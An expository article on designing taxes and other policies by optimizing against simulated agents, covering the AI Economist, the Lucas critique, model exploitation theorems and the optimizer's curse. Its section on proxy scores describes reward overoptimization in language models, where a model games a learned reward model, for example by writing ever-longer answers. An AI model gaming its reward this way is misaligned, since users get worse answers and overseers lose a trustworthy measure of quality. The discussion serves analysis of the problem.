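# Policies optimized in simulation that exploit errors in the simulated agents

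## How a policy is optimized in a simulated population

Simulation-based policy optimization designs public rules, such as income taxes, subsidies or epidemic restrictions, by testing very many candidates on a computer model of the people they would affect. An optimizing program, the planner, chooses the policy. Other programs, the simulated agents, stand in for people or firms and react to it. The simulator consists of these agents and the code for markets, time, accounting and scoring. It gives each policy a score, called its simulated welfare, and the planner keeps whatever raises that score. Policy overfitting occurs when the gain depends on features of one simulator that reality lacks, so it disappears when real people respond.

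Such a tool would be useful to governments because they can seldom experiment with a whole tax code. Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* explains that the usual tax models compute the bill of each person in a file of anonymized tax returns, then adjust for behaviour using estimates from earlier research. Those estimates cover only a few responses and are most reliable for small changes to existing law. A simulated population that reacts by itself could in principle be used to test rules that no country has tried. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the wider effort to learn auctions, taxes and other social rules in this way with neural networks.

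### The loop between planner and agents

In each round the planner proposes a policy, say a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The simulated agents work, trade and save under it for a fixed stretch of simulated time. The simulator then condenses what happened to them into a single number, and the planner shifts its next proposal towards whatever scored better. Agents that learn also revise their own behaviour as the rounds go by. Formally, the planner is looking for the policy τ that maximizes

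W(τ, b*(τ))

where W is simulated welfare and b*(τ) is the agents' best response, the behaviour that serves each of them best under τ once they have fully adapted. This is a nested problem: nobody can score a tax properly without first working out how the agents would settle down under it. Solving the inner problem afresh for every candidate costs too much, so most programs update planner and agents side by side and rely on the agents to keep up.

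One method planners use to improve their proposals is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions partly at random and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a reward. The simulator only has to supply the reward. In an example from Brookings, a program playing the video game Pong first moves its paddle aimlessly and ends up returning every ball.

Gradient optimization uses more information. It calculates how much welfare would change if each tax rate rose slightly, then moves all the rates in the direction that improves welfare. A crude way to get these slopes is to rerun the simulation once for each rate, with that rate slightly changed. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the chain rule through the simulator's own code, which yields all the slopes from one run. Yes-or-no choices, such as whether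 a worker joins a firm, produce jumps with no useful slope, so the modeller has to rewrite those steps. The paper uses the slopes to fit models to data and test the models' sensitivity, but a planner can also use them to optimize policy. A language model can also act as the planner. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one proposes tax schedules and learns from the resulting scores within its prompt.

### Three kinds of simulated agent

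The oldest kind of agent follows rules that a modeller wrote by hand. In Sugarscape, a model from 1996, each agent moves to the free cell within sight that holds the most sugar, and this one rule produces an unequal distribution of wealth. Such rules are easy to inspect and take little computation to run, even for large populations. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) points out that writing them requires a lot of knowledge about how people behave, which limits the method to well-understood settings. The rules also stay the same when the policy changes, unless the modeller included a reaction to the change.

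Agents with learned behaviour have a goal instead of a rule, typically a formula that weighs income against effort, and they learn how to pursue it through reinforcement learning. They do react to a new tax, but how they react depends on the formula and on the actions the code allows.

The newest kind of simulated agent is a language model that receives a description of a person and answers as that person would. Because the model was trained on a vast amount of human writing, nobody needs to specify a utility function. The evidence on its accuracy is mixed. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites work by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated respondents matched the broad averages of human surveys, but their answers varied too little from one respondent to another and changed with the wording of the prompt.

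### The AI Economist

The field's founding work is the AI Economist, a system from Salesforce Research and Harvard that designs taxes. The idea of using reinforcement learning to set policy in a simulated economy goes back to at least 2004, according to Brookings, but the AI Economist used modern neural networks and trained the planner and the simulated taxpayers together. Later work builds on it.

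Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, set their experiments in a toy economy called Gather-Trade-Build. Either four agents share a map of 25 by 25 cells, or ten agents share a map of 40 by 40. They gather wood and stone, trade them for coins, and use one unit of each to build a house. A house pays its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill, which differs between agents and never changes. Moving, gathering, trading and building all require labour. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets tax rates for seven fixed brackets, in steps of five percentage points. At the end of the year, the simulator collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among the agents.

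Each agent learns to maximize the utility

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the agent's stock of coins after tax, L is the labour it has accumulated, and η, a positive number, governs how fast an extra coin loses value as the stock grows. Zheng and colleagues gave the planner one of two objectives. The utilitarian objective averages the agents' utilities with weights inversely proportional to income, so that the poor count for more. The alternative multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is a rescaled Gini index that runs from 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all own the same.

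Training the agents and the planner together from scratch does not work. Untrained agents are penalized for working and taxed before they have learned to earn, and many learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained in stages. For the first 50 million steps, they levied no tax and gradually introduced the penalty for working. They then trained for a billion steps with taxes, gradually raising a cap on the top rate. Early in this phase, they made the planner set nearly random rates, which exposed the agents to a wide range of tax schedules before it began to optimize. When the planner began optimizing too soon, it failed to improve, partly because poorly adapted agents distorted its score.

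*The AI Economist* first tested its method in a one-step economy of 100 agents, where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the optimal tax. The planner recovered almost the same schedule. In Gather-Trade-Build with four agents, it beat the Saez tax by about 8% on utilitarian welfare and about 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The paper's first preprint (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) had reported a 16% gain in the trade-off between equality and productivity.

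Saez's formula needs an elasticity, a number for how strongly income reacts to the tax rate. Standard regression on data from the simulation put it at about 0.87, but a value near 3 gave the highest welfare. Zheng and colleagues used the value that gave the highest welfare, which made the comparison fairer to Saez. They attribute much of the gap between the two values to trade. When a high tax leads the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone, the poorer agents who sell them lose income too, and the Saez analysis assumes there are no such indirect effects. So the planner may well have found something true about this economy, but it may not be true of others, and the 2022 article states that its conclusions "are not meant to be applied in the real world".

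Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking of taxes depends on the chosen welfare measure and on people not responding in ways the simulator leaves out. Among the later work he describes, TaxAI, an environment calibrated to US data, raised the population to as many as ten thousand households that work, save and consume. Other groups have trained planners to set interest rates, and in RICE-N simulated regions negotiate over climate policy. In the TaxAI simulator, a 2025 method by Mi and colleagues, in which a government moves first and a large population responds, produced a tax schedule with four times the output per head of the Saez tax and nineteen times that of the 2022 US federal schedule. No tax reform on record has had a comparable effect, so the result is a better reason to inspect the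 simulator than to change the tax code.

### The Lucas critique and what co-adaptation fixes

Economists have long known one way in which a policy can look good in a model and fail outside it. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), attacked the large forecasting models of the time. They treated the economy as a function F with parameters θ, which describe how people consume, invest and set prices:

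next state = F(current state, policy, θ, random shocks)

Modellers estimated θ from past data and held it fixed while they compared policies. But θ reflects decisions people made with the old policy in mind. Under a new policy, people decide differently and θ changes, so the comparison is invalid even if the model forecasts the next few quarters well.

Lucas's treatment of the Phillips curve, the observed link between inflation and economic activity, shows how this goes wrong. Suppose sellers see their own price rise but cannot tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are rising. They supply a little more whenever inflation exceeds what they expected. While average inflation holds steady, the data appear to show a dependable trade-off in which higher inflation brings higher output. A government that permanently raises inflation to exploit this trade-off gains no lasting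 output, because sellers come to expect the higher rate. An optimizer using a model that treated this trade-off as fixed would have recommended the higher inflation. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026), drawing on Leeper and Zha, argues that small interventions may avoid the problem if the public takes a long time to notice them. Lucas warned, however, that some changes, such as an openly temporary tax surcharge, alter spending at once.

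Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) wrote in a later preprint of *The AI Economist* that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its agents adapt along with the policy, and they repeated the claim in the published article. Lucas objected to holding behaviour fixed while the policy varies. The framework meets that objection, provided that training has brought the agents to their best response to the new tax. Rawat interprets convergence in the field as generally meaning that training stopped changing the policy, which is a weaker condition than reaching a best response.

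A simulator with learning agents supplies the model Lucas wanted of how θ depends on policy, but the learning doesn't ensure that the model is correct. The agents' responses depend on their utility formula, their information and the actions they are permitted to take. Zheng and colleagues tuned skills, labour costs and η so that incomes under a US-style tax roughly matched the American distribution of 2018. Many different populations could produce that distribution under one tax but respond differently to another. Brookings calls the learned agents "preternaturally rational" and notes that human players of the same game often achieved lower utility. *LLM Economist* offers another remedy for the Lucas critique by having its simulated citizens periodically vote on who sets the tax. Voting lets the rules evolve, but it doesn't ensure that the citizens react to taxes as people do.

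### Four sources of a false gain

Reformers compare a proposed policy with the status quo policy, the rule now in force. For a proposal τ and a status quo τ₀, the gain that a simulator reports breaks down as

reported gain = true gain + [error(τ) − error(τ₀)] + noise

An error that inflates both scores equally cancels out, but errors that favour the new policy produce false gains. These errors have three origins, and chance (the noise term) is a fourth source of false gains.

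As the discussion of Lucas suggests, simulated agents can respond to a policy differently from real people. For example, agents in Gather-Trade-Build cannot conceal income. A planner in that world can raise a tax rate past the point where real taxpayers would start to under-report, and its score will include revenue that a real treasury would not receive.

Faulty code and time limits can also create errors for a policy to exploit, even when the agents' goals are lifelike. Rawat describes a model in which households spend down their wealth just before the simulation ends, which pushes interest rates up and wages down. Spending this way is sensible if the world ends on a known date, but the resulting changes in rates and wages are an artifact, meaning they come from the program and have no counterpart in a real economy. A policy could earn a high score by profiting from them.

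A faulty welfare measure misleads even when the simulator predicts behaviour perfectly. Equality times productivity ignores labour, so a tax that made everyone work longer for slightly more coins would score as an improvement even if it lowered every agent's utility. Zheng and colleagues found that the choice of measure also affects how taxes rank. The Saez tax always beat the US-style tax on the utilitarian objective but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

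The simulation and the training both use random numbers, so a policy may outperform others by luck. Repeating the training removes much of this risk. In the main Gather-Trade-Build setting, Zheng and colleagues trained the planner ten times from different random seeds, and runs in the same setting produced similar schedules. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the 8% and 12%. Repetition would not have removed a coding mistake or a wrong utility formula, which would have been present in all ten runs.

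A policy's strangeness doesn't show whether its gain is false, because real discoveries can be just as surprising. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* describes a gain that held up with real people. The researchers fitted neural networks to the play of human groups who shared a renewable resource, trained a planner against these simulated players, and tested the resulting allocation policy on new groups of people. The policy sustained exchange and outperformed standard schemes, such as equal shares, on total returns and equality. However, the game was small and the simulated players were fitted to data from the same game, which are about the easiest conditions for a policy to carry over from simulation to people.

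Tax gaming by simulated agents is not necessarily a fault. High earners in Gather-Trade-Build learned to shift work between years so that more of their income fell into low-rate brackets. They did this without breaking rules or hiding anything, and real taxpayers time their income too. A planner that encounters gaming in simulation has to design around it. The AI Economist lost revenue to gaming but still collected more than the other taxes did. The danger arises when simulated agents never learn to game a tax that scores well only if nobody games it.

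## Why optimizing against an imperfect model finds its errors

A planner chooses the policy with the highest simulated score, so it tends to select policies that the simulator overrates. If two taxes would have the same real effect, it picks the one whose simulated score is too high. Searching more policies makes it more likely to find one with a large error in its favour. The simulator's errors do limited harm when someone chooses a policy for other reasons, because they may either raise or lower that policy's score.

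Two fields have studied this problem closely. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to improve its behaviour, but the model's predictions of what happens next can be wrong. In language model training, developers optimize the model against a learned score for how much people like an answer, which may not match how good the answer is.

### Models that rank policies in opposite order

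Both fields usually describe the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, and the decision-maker takes an action. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function scores the step. The value J of a policy is the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, defines model exploitation in these terms. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

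J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is reality and T′ is the simulator, a planner that compares these two policies in the simulator will pick the worse one. The definition concerns how the policies are ranked, not how large the errors are. A simulator that overstates the revenue from every tax by half still ranks the taxes correctly by revenue, but a much smaller error that affects only one tax can reverse a close ranking.

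For example, suppose a government wants to raise revenue from taxpayers who each earn 100 coins a year. Tax A takes 30% and tax B takes 40%. In reality, nobody hides income under tax A. Under tax B everyone reports in the first year, but each year after that a fifth of those still reporting begin to hide all their income, and they never stop. The simulated agents, like those in the AI Economist, have no way to hide income. Over five years, tax A raises 150 coins per taxpayer both in the simulator and in reality. Tax B raises 200 coins in the simulator, but in reality it raises

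40 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096) ≈ 134 coins

The simulator therefore ranks B ahead by 50 coins, although A is actually better by about 16. Over three years, the simulator would have ranked the taxes correctly, because B raises more at first (98 coins against 90) and A overtakes it in the fourth year.

### How common reversals are

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that reversals are nearly unavoidable when there are many policies. If a set of policies contains some policy and every slight adjustment of it, any two transition models are exploitable on that set unless they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result also holds for the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best, so considering only good policies doesn't help.

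An example with two tax rates illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose that raising the top rate by one point adds 3 to simulated welfare and 1 to real welfare, while raising the bottom rate by one point adds 1 to simulated welfare and 3 to real welfare. Raising either rate improves both simulated and real welfare. But if the planner raises the top rate by a point and lowers the bottom rate by a point, simulated welfare rises by 2 and real welfare falls by 2. Such a harmful trade exists wherever the simulated and real slopes point in different directions. The paper shows that if the slopes point the same way throughout even a small region, simulated and real welfare must give the same ranking of all policies.

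In this example, a planner that starts by raising both rates also improves real welfare. The harm begins when no such changes remain and the planner can improve its score only by raising one rate and lowering the other.

Limiting the choice to a few policies does not, in general, prevent a faulty model from reversing their ranking. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under mild conditions, any finite set of policies allows some imperfect reward function that never reverses the ranking of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same conditions do not guarantee an equivalent result for transition models, and it leaves open which conditions would. In the paper's counterexample, no reversal can occur because every possible transition model ranks the three policies the same way. But the ranking of the two taxes above does reverse.

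These theorems show that the set contains a reversed pair, but not that a planner will choose the worse member of that pair or that the loss would be large.

### How a one-step error grows

The possible size of the loss depends on how errors build up over a run. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far an imperfect model can misjudge any policy. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the model's reward is never wrong by more than ε_R in a single step. Suppose also that its probabilities for the next state, compared with the true ones and summed over all states, are never wrong by more than ε_T. Over H steps, the model's value for any policy is then wrong by at most

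ε_R · H + ε_T · H(H − 1)/4

Errors in the reward add up. An error in the transition model can have a larger effect, because a run that enters the wrong state may receive the wrong reward at every remaining step. The part of the bound due to transition errors therefore grows roughly with the square of the horizon, H.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this formula exaggerates the danger in long runs. It assumes that the model can misplace a fresh share of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than 100%. They instead tracked how much probability the true and modelled runs still have in common. After t steps this is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. If the rewards are correct, the error is therefore at most

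H − (2/ε_T) · [1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H]

The tax example reaches this limit exactly. The simulator assigns a fifth of the probability to the wrong outcomes each year, so ε_T is 0.4. Over five years the formula gives 1.64 times tax B's yearly revenue, or about 66 coins, which is the gap between the simulated revenue of 200 and the real revenue of 134.

The table applies both formulas to a much better model, which misplaces 1% of the probability at each step (ε_T = 0.02) and has no reward error.

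| Steps | Highest possible value | Original bound on the error | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

A run in the AI Economist lasts 1,000 steps, so an error of 1% per step could distort a policy's estimated value by 90% of the full range of possible values. A planner that chooses the policy with the highest estimated value can lose up to twice the maximum error in these estimates, because the estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one.

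*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tighter lemma to work out how far ahead a planner can safely look. For this purpose it relaxes the definition of exploitation, so that a reversal counts only if each model prefers its own favourite by more than a tolerance ε. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step. With discounting, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that still matter. No reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

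H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of one step's maximum reward (ε = 1) and a 1% model error, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.1% extends it to only about 33 steps.

A tax simulator that works in yearly steps and discounts the future by about 3.3% a year has an effective horizon of 30 years. If the government tolerates a reversal worth one year's maximum welfare, then under the formula the simulator can misplace at most about 0.12% of the probability in any year. Comparisons with past data could not establish that accuracy for a tax that nobody has tried.

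A policy that misses the safe horizon isn't necessarily bad, because the formula covers the worst case. The paper compares its bound with the actual reversals in a few small examples, where a policy's value can be at most 10. The examples show that a simulator's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the harm its errors can cause. One pair of models differed by up to 81% of the probability in a step, but their largest reversal was 0.66. Another pair differed by up to 64% and had a reversal of 4.35. A third pair differed by 14% and ranked the tested policies identically.

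### When short simulated runs avoid the problem

Some experiments have found little or no exploitation. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained programs to control simulated robots. Their method records how the robot moves and trains a group of neural networks to predict what it will do next. It then uses the networks to simulate many short runs, starting from situations the robot has actually been in, and improves the program using these runs. The improved program controls the robot, which produces data for the next round.

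For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the returns that the model predicted for a trained program correlated highly with the returns the program actually earned. On the other tasks, too, the model tended to underestimate real returns, whereas exploitation would make it overestimate them. Single-step simulated runs gave much of the benefit, and the best schedule for Hopper lengthened the runs gradually from 1 step to 15. The model was accurate enough to simulate 200 steps, but training on runs that long worked less well, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

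Short simulated runs leave less time for errors to build up. In Janner and colleagues' analysis, the harm from model error grows in proportion to the length of these short runs, but with the square of the effective horizon for full-length runs. Starting the runs from real situations also keeps the model close to data it has seen. When the program finds an error that raises its score, the next round of real data can correct it.

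Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, report a similar result for a program that uses gradients to plan a few steps ahead, takes only the first step and then plans again. On Acrobot Swingup, where the program must swing up a two-link pendulum, predicted returns were close to actual returns. They tentatively attribute this to the short planning horizon and constant replanning. On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, a related method overestimated its future returns early in training and underestimated them later.

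This is encouraging evidence for robot control, but it does not directly test whether the model ranks policies correctly. The Hopper comparison followed only one trained policy, so it could not show whether the model would misrank two. In both studies, "reality" was itself a physics simulator, where researchers can collect as much data as they like.

Short simulation runs are often unsuitable for tax or climate policies because they end before the main effects appear. A tax may change what people study, where they live and when they retire, and emissions today affect the climate for decades. A modeller could add an estimate of what happens after the run ends, as Spieler and Behnke's method does, but for an untried tax there are no real outcomes from which to learn that estimate. Governments also cannot replan at every step, and people who expect frequent changes will behave differently from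 people who expect a tax to last. Short runs are more promising for epidemic restrictions, because their effects on infections appear within weeks and officials can revise them as data arrive.

### Pushing a proxy score too far

A planner can also go wrong with a perfect transition model if its reward is faulty. Language models provide the best measurements of this problem. Their developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to give answers that score highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of optimizing more and more strongly for that score.

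Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used its choices to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold reward. The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first and then fell, a pattern called reward overoptimization.

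Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model had moved with the KL divergence, which compares its current distribution of answers with the one it started from and is zero when the two are the same. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward R:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both formulas, α controls the initial rise and β how soon the curve turns down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

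The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero, which is at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers, and returns to zero when d is 4. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold reward peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4.

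Random noise in the proxy would not by itself explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers that score one point higher on the proxy then raises the gold reward by half a point on average, so stronger selection never lowers the expected gold reward.

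Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better. The language model then produces longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly explains that strong optimization leads to regions the training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

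Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted their results, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the language model may move up to a KL divergence of K, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

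√min(log M, K)

Moving further from the starting model raises the achievable gain until the distance, K, reaches about log M. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to support more improvement, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The derivation assumes that the true rewards are normally distributed and treats training as picking the best of many random draws using limited comparisons.

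Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. However, log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √log M when the same proxy learned from noisy comparisons. The results are therefore strong evidence for slow, logarithmic growth but weak evidence for the square root. Over this 500-fold increase in comparisons, √log M grows by only 40%.

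### Where the parallels hold for policy design

In a simulated economy, the agents' behaviour helps determine what happens next, so an error in their behaviour is an error in the transition model. An error in the welfare formula is an error in the reward. The simulation lemma applies to both. Over 100 steps, a reward error of 0.01 per step can distort a policy's value by at most 1 point, while misplacing 1% of the probability per step can distort it by 36.6. The agents therefore need particular care in long simulations. A reversal in the ranking of policies is not enough to identify which part is wrong, because *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for any reversal a faulty transition model produces, there is a faulty reward that could have produced the same one.

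The paper describes the Lucas critique as an example of the same failure in macroeconomics. But the paper's theorems assume that each transition model stays fixed, so they apply best once the simulated agents have reached their best response to each policy.

The overoptimization curves apply less well to tax policy. They use KL divergence, which compares probability distributions over answers and has no natural equivalent for two fixed tax schedules. Even for language models, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. A government therefore cannot use the curves to determine how far it can safely move a tax rate. A planner setting seven tax rates also has much less freedom than a language model, which may limit how many errors the planner can exploit.

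Gao and colleagues could compute the gold reward at every stage and see where it peaked, but a government sees only simulated welfare, which may keep rising long after real welfare has begun to fall.

Developers of robots and language models can also collect new data as they go. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, with fresh human feedback and a new proxy for each, raises the final gold reward by β · d · log k over the same total distance. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. In the reinforcement learning example above, using two rounds would raise the gain at the original peak from 1.36 to about 2.30. To do the same with a tax, a government would have to enact an intermediate version, wait for people to adapt and refit the simulator to their behaviour. Each round could take years.

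## Estimating how much of a simulated gain is selection error

When a planner has compared thousands of taxes, the highest score is probably too high, even if the simulator is right on average about each tax. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article on decision analysis. The right deduction depends on the source of the errors, and for some errors it can't be calculated from the simulator alone.

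### The optimizer's curse

Let W_i be the true welfare of policy i and Ŵ_i its simulated score. Suppose every score is unbiased, so that the average of Ŵ_i over many repetitions is W_i. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the averages. Taking a maximum is a convex function, so

E[max Ŵ_i] ≥ max E[Ŵ_i] = max W_i

The left side is the average score a planner reports. The right side is the true welfare of the best policy, which the planner's chosen policy cannot exceed. So the reported score is too high on average, unless the planner is certain to pick the best policy.

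For example, two equally good policies might each have a score that is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's score is on average half a point too high. If both scores always err in the same direction, the average overstatement is zero. This is a good reason to run all candidates on the same random seeds, so that their scores tend to err in the same direction.

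The overstatement grows with the number of policies compared. The table is for equally good policies whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors, so the winner's whole advantage comes from error. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for up to ten policies. The last row uses an approximation from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

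| Policies compared | Average overstatement of the winner, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 |

If the errors are independent across reforms and have a standard deviation of 5 welfare points, the best of 100 reforms with no real benefit will appear to gain about 12.5 points. A planner that adjusts tax rates in small steps compares many nearly identical schedules, whose errors are also nearly identical. Calculating the selection error from the number of schedules tried would therefore overestimate it, and nobody knows how many independent schedules they are equivalent to.

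Real differences between policies reduce the overstatement, because the best policy then wins more often on merit. Smith and Winkler calculated this effect for three policies with equally spaced true values, but their simulation contained an error. Their corrected figures (2007) show the overstatement falling much more slowly as the spacing grows. With a spacing of one standard deviation, the average overstatement is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original, even though the planner picks the best policy 73% of the time. With a spacing of two, it is 0.21, compared with 0.05.

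The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that the naive estimate of the top-scoring policy's value is too optimistic, though the curse doesn't make that policy a bad choice. The overestimate matters when a government has to decide whether a gain is worth the cost of a reform, or when some scores are much noisier than others.

### Shrinking the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy treats the score as a noisy measurement and combines it with a prior, a probability distribution for the true gain that the analyst sets before seeing the score. Suppose the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and the simulator's error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. After a simulated gain of g, the expected true gain is

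m + [s² / (s² + σ²)] · (g − m)

For example, a planner reports a gain of 12 points. The analyst expects reforms of this kind to have true effects centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and puts the standard deviation of the simulator's error at 6. The multiplier is 16/(16 + 36), or about 0.31, so the estimated true gain is about 3.7 points. This estimate has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so there is a 13% chance that the reform does harm.

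Shrinkage can also change which policy ranks first. If a second reform has a simulated gain of only 8 points but an error of 3, its estimated gain shrinks to 5.1, which is higher than the first reform's shrunken estimate.

The corrected gain needs no further deduction for the number of policies searched. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post, gives a short proof: the corrected gain is the average true gain given all the scores the planner saw, so choosing the policy with the largest corrected gain adds no bias. The proof requires the prior to match the actual spread of true gains. According to the post, people usually choose a prior that is too wide, which leaves some of the bias in place.

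The result depends heavily on the prior. In the example, a prior standard deviation of 2 would shrink the 12 points to 1.2, while a standard deviation of 8 would shrink them only to 7.7. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian estimates are arguably most sensitive to the prior after a winner has been selected. The measured effects of past reforms are a safer basis for the prior than the gains of other simulated policies, because the simulated gains may all share an error.

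Ben-Haim objects that analysts often have no good source for these distributions. He instead sets a minimum acceptable gain and asks how large the errors could become before a policy fell short of it. For a single policy, this robustness is the simulated gain minus the minimum, divided by the policy's typical error. With a minimum of 2 points, the reform with the gain of 12 has a robustness of (12 − 2)/6, or 1.7, and the reform with the gain of 8 has a robustness of (8 − 2)/3, or 2. If the minimum is above 4 points, the reform with the gain of 12 is more robust. This method avoids a prior, but it still requires an estimate of the error, and it doesn't produce a corrected gain.

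### Errors that more runs do not remove

Averaging over m independent runs divides the variance of the seed noise by m but leaves the model's own error unchanged:

σ² = σ²_seed / m + σ²_model

Suppose the error of 6 points in the example came from a single run, with a standard deviation of 4.8 for seed noise and 3.6 for model error (4.8² + 3.6² = 36). Averaging a hundred runs would reduce the seed noise to 0.48, but the total error would fall only to about 3.6 because averaging doesn't reduce the model error. If the average gain were still 12, it would shrink to 6.6, and ten thousand runs would give the same answer. An analyst who counted only the seed noise would shrink the gain to 11.8 and greatly overstate the reform's effect.

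Model error can come from the agents' form or from their parameters, such as how much simulated workers dislike labour. Usually a range of parameter values fits the data, so the modeller can draw many values from that range, rescore the new and status quo policies with each draw, and see how much the gain varies. If a large part of the gain depends on a few draws, σ should be large.

An error of form is something the model leaves out or gets structurally wrong, such as agents' ability to hide income. Redrawing the agents' parameters doesn't add that ability, so the gain may be almost identical across a thousand draws and still be false. The spread across draws is therefore only a lower limit on σ_model.

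### Simulation optimization bias

Roboticists have turned the same idea into a test that runs during training. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers on many versions of a physics simulator, each with different masses, friction coefficients and delays. They defined simulation optimization bias as

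E[max_θ Ĵ_n(θ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)]

Here θ is the policy, ξ is one draw of the simulator's parameters, J is the score and Ĵ_n is the average score over n draws. The first term is the best average score over a finite sample of simulators, and the second is the best average score over all simulators. The difference cannot be negative, again by Jensen's inequality.

Suppose that the ideal tax rate varies between simulators with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that a rate's score in each simulator is minus the square of its distance from that simulator's ideal. The best possible average score is −100. A planner who samples ten simulators and picks the average of their ideal rates reports −90 on average, because the rate was fitted to those ten. On new simulators, that rate averages −110. The reported score is therefore 20 points too high on average. Simulation optimization bias,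 the gap between the reported score and the best possible one, accounts for 10 points, and the planner's slightly wrong rate accounts for the other 10.

In practice, nobody can compute the best average over all simulators. Muratore and colleagues therefore estimate a related quantity, the optimality gap, which is how far a candidate policy falls short of the best one:

1. Train a candidate policy on one set of simulators.
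2. Draw several new sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Score the candidate and each reference on the reference's own simulators, with identical random seeds.
4. Average the reference's advantage and use resampling to calculate an upper confidence limit.
5. If the limit is above a chosen threshold, repeat with more simulators.

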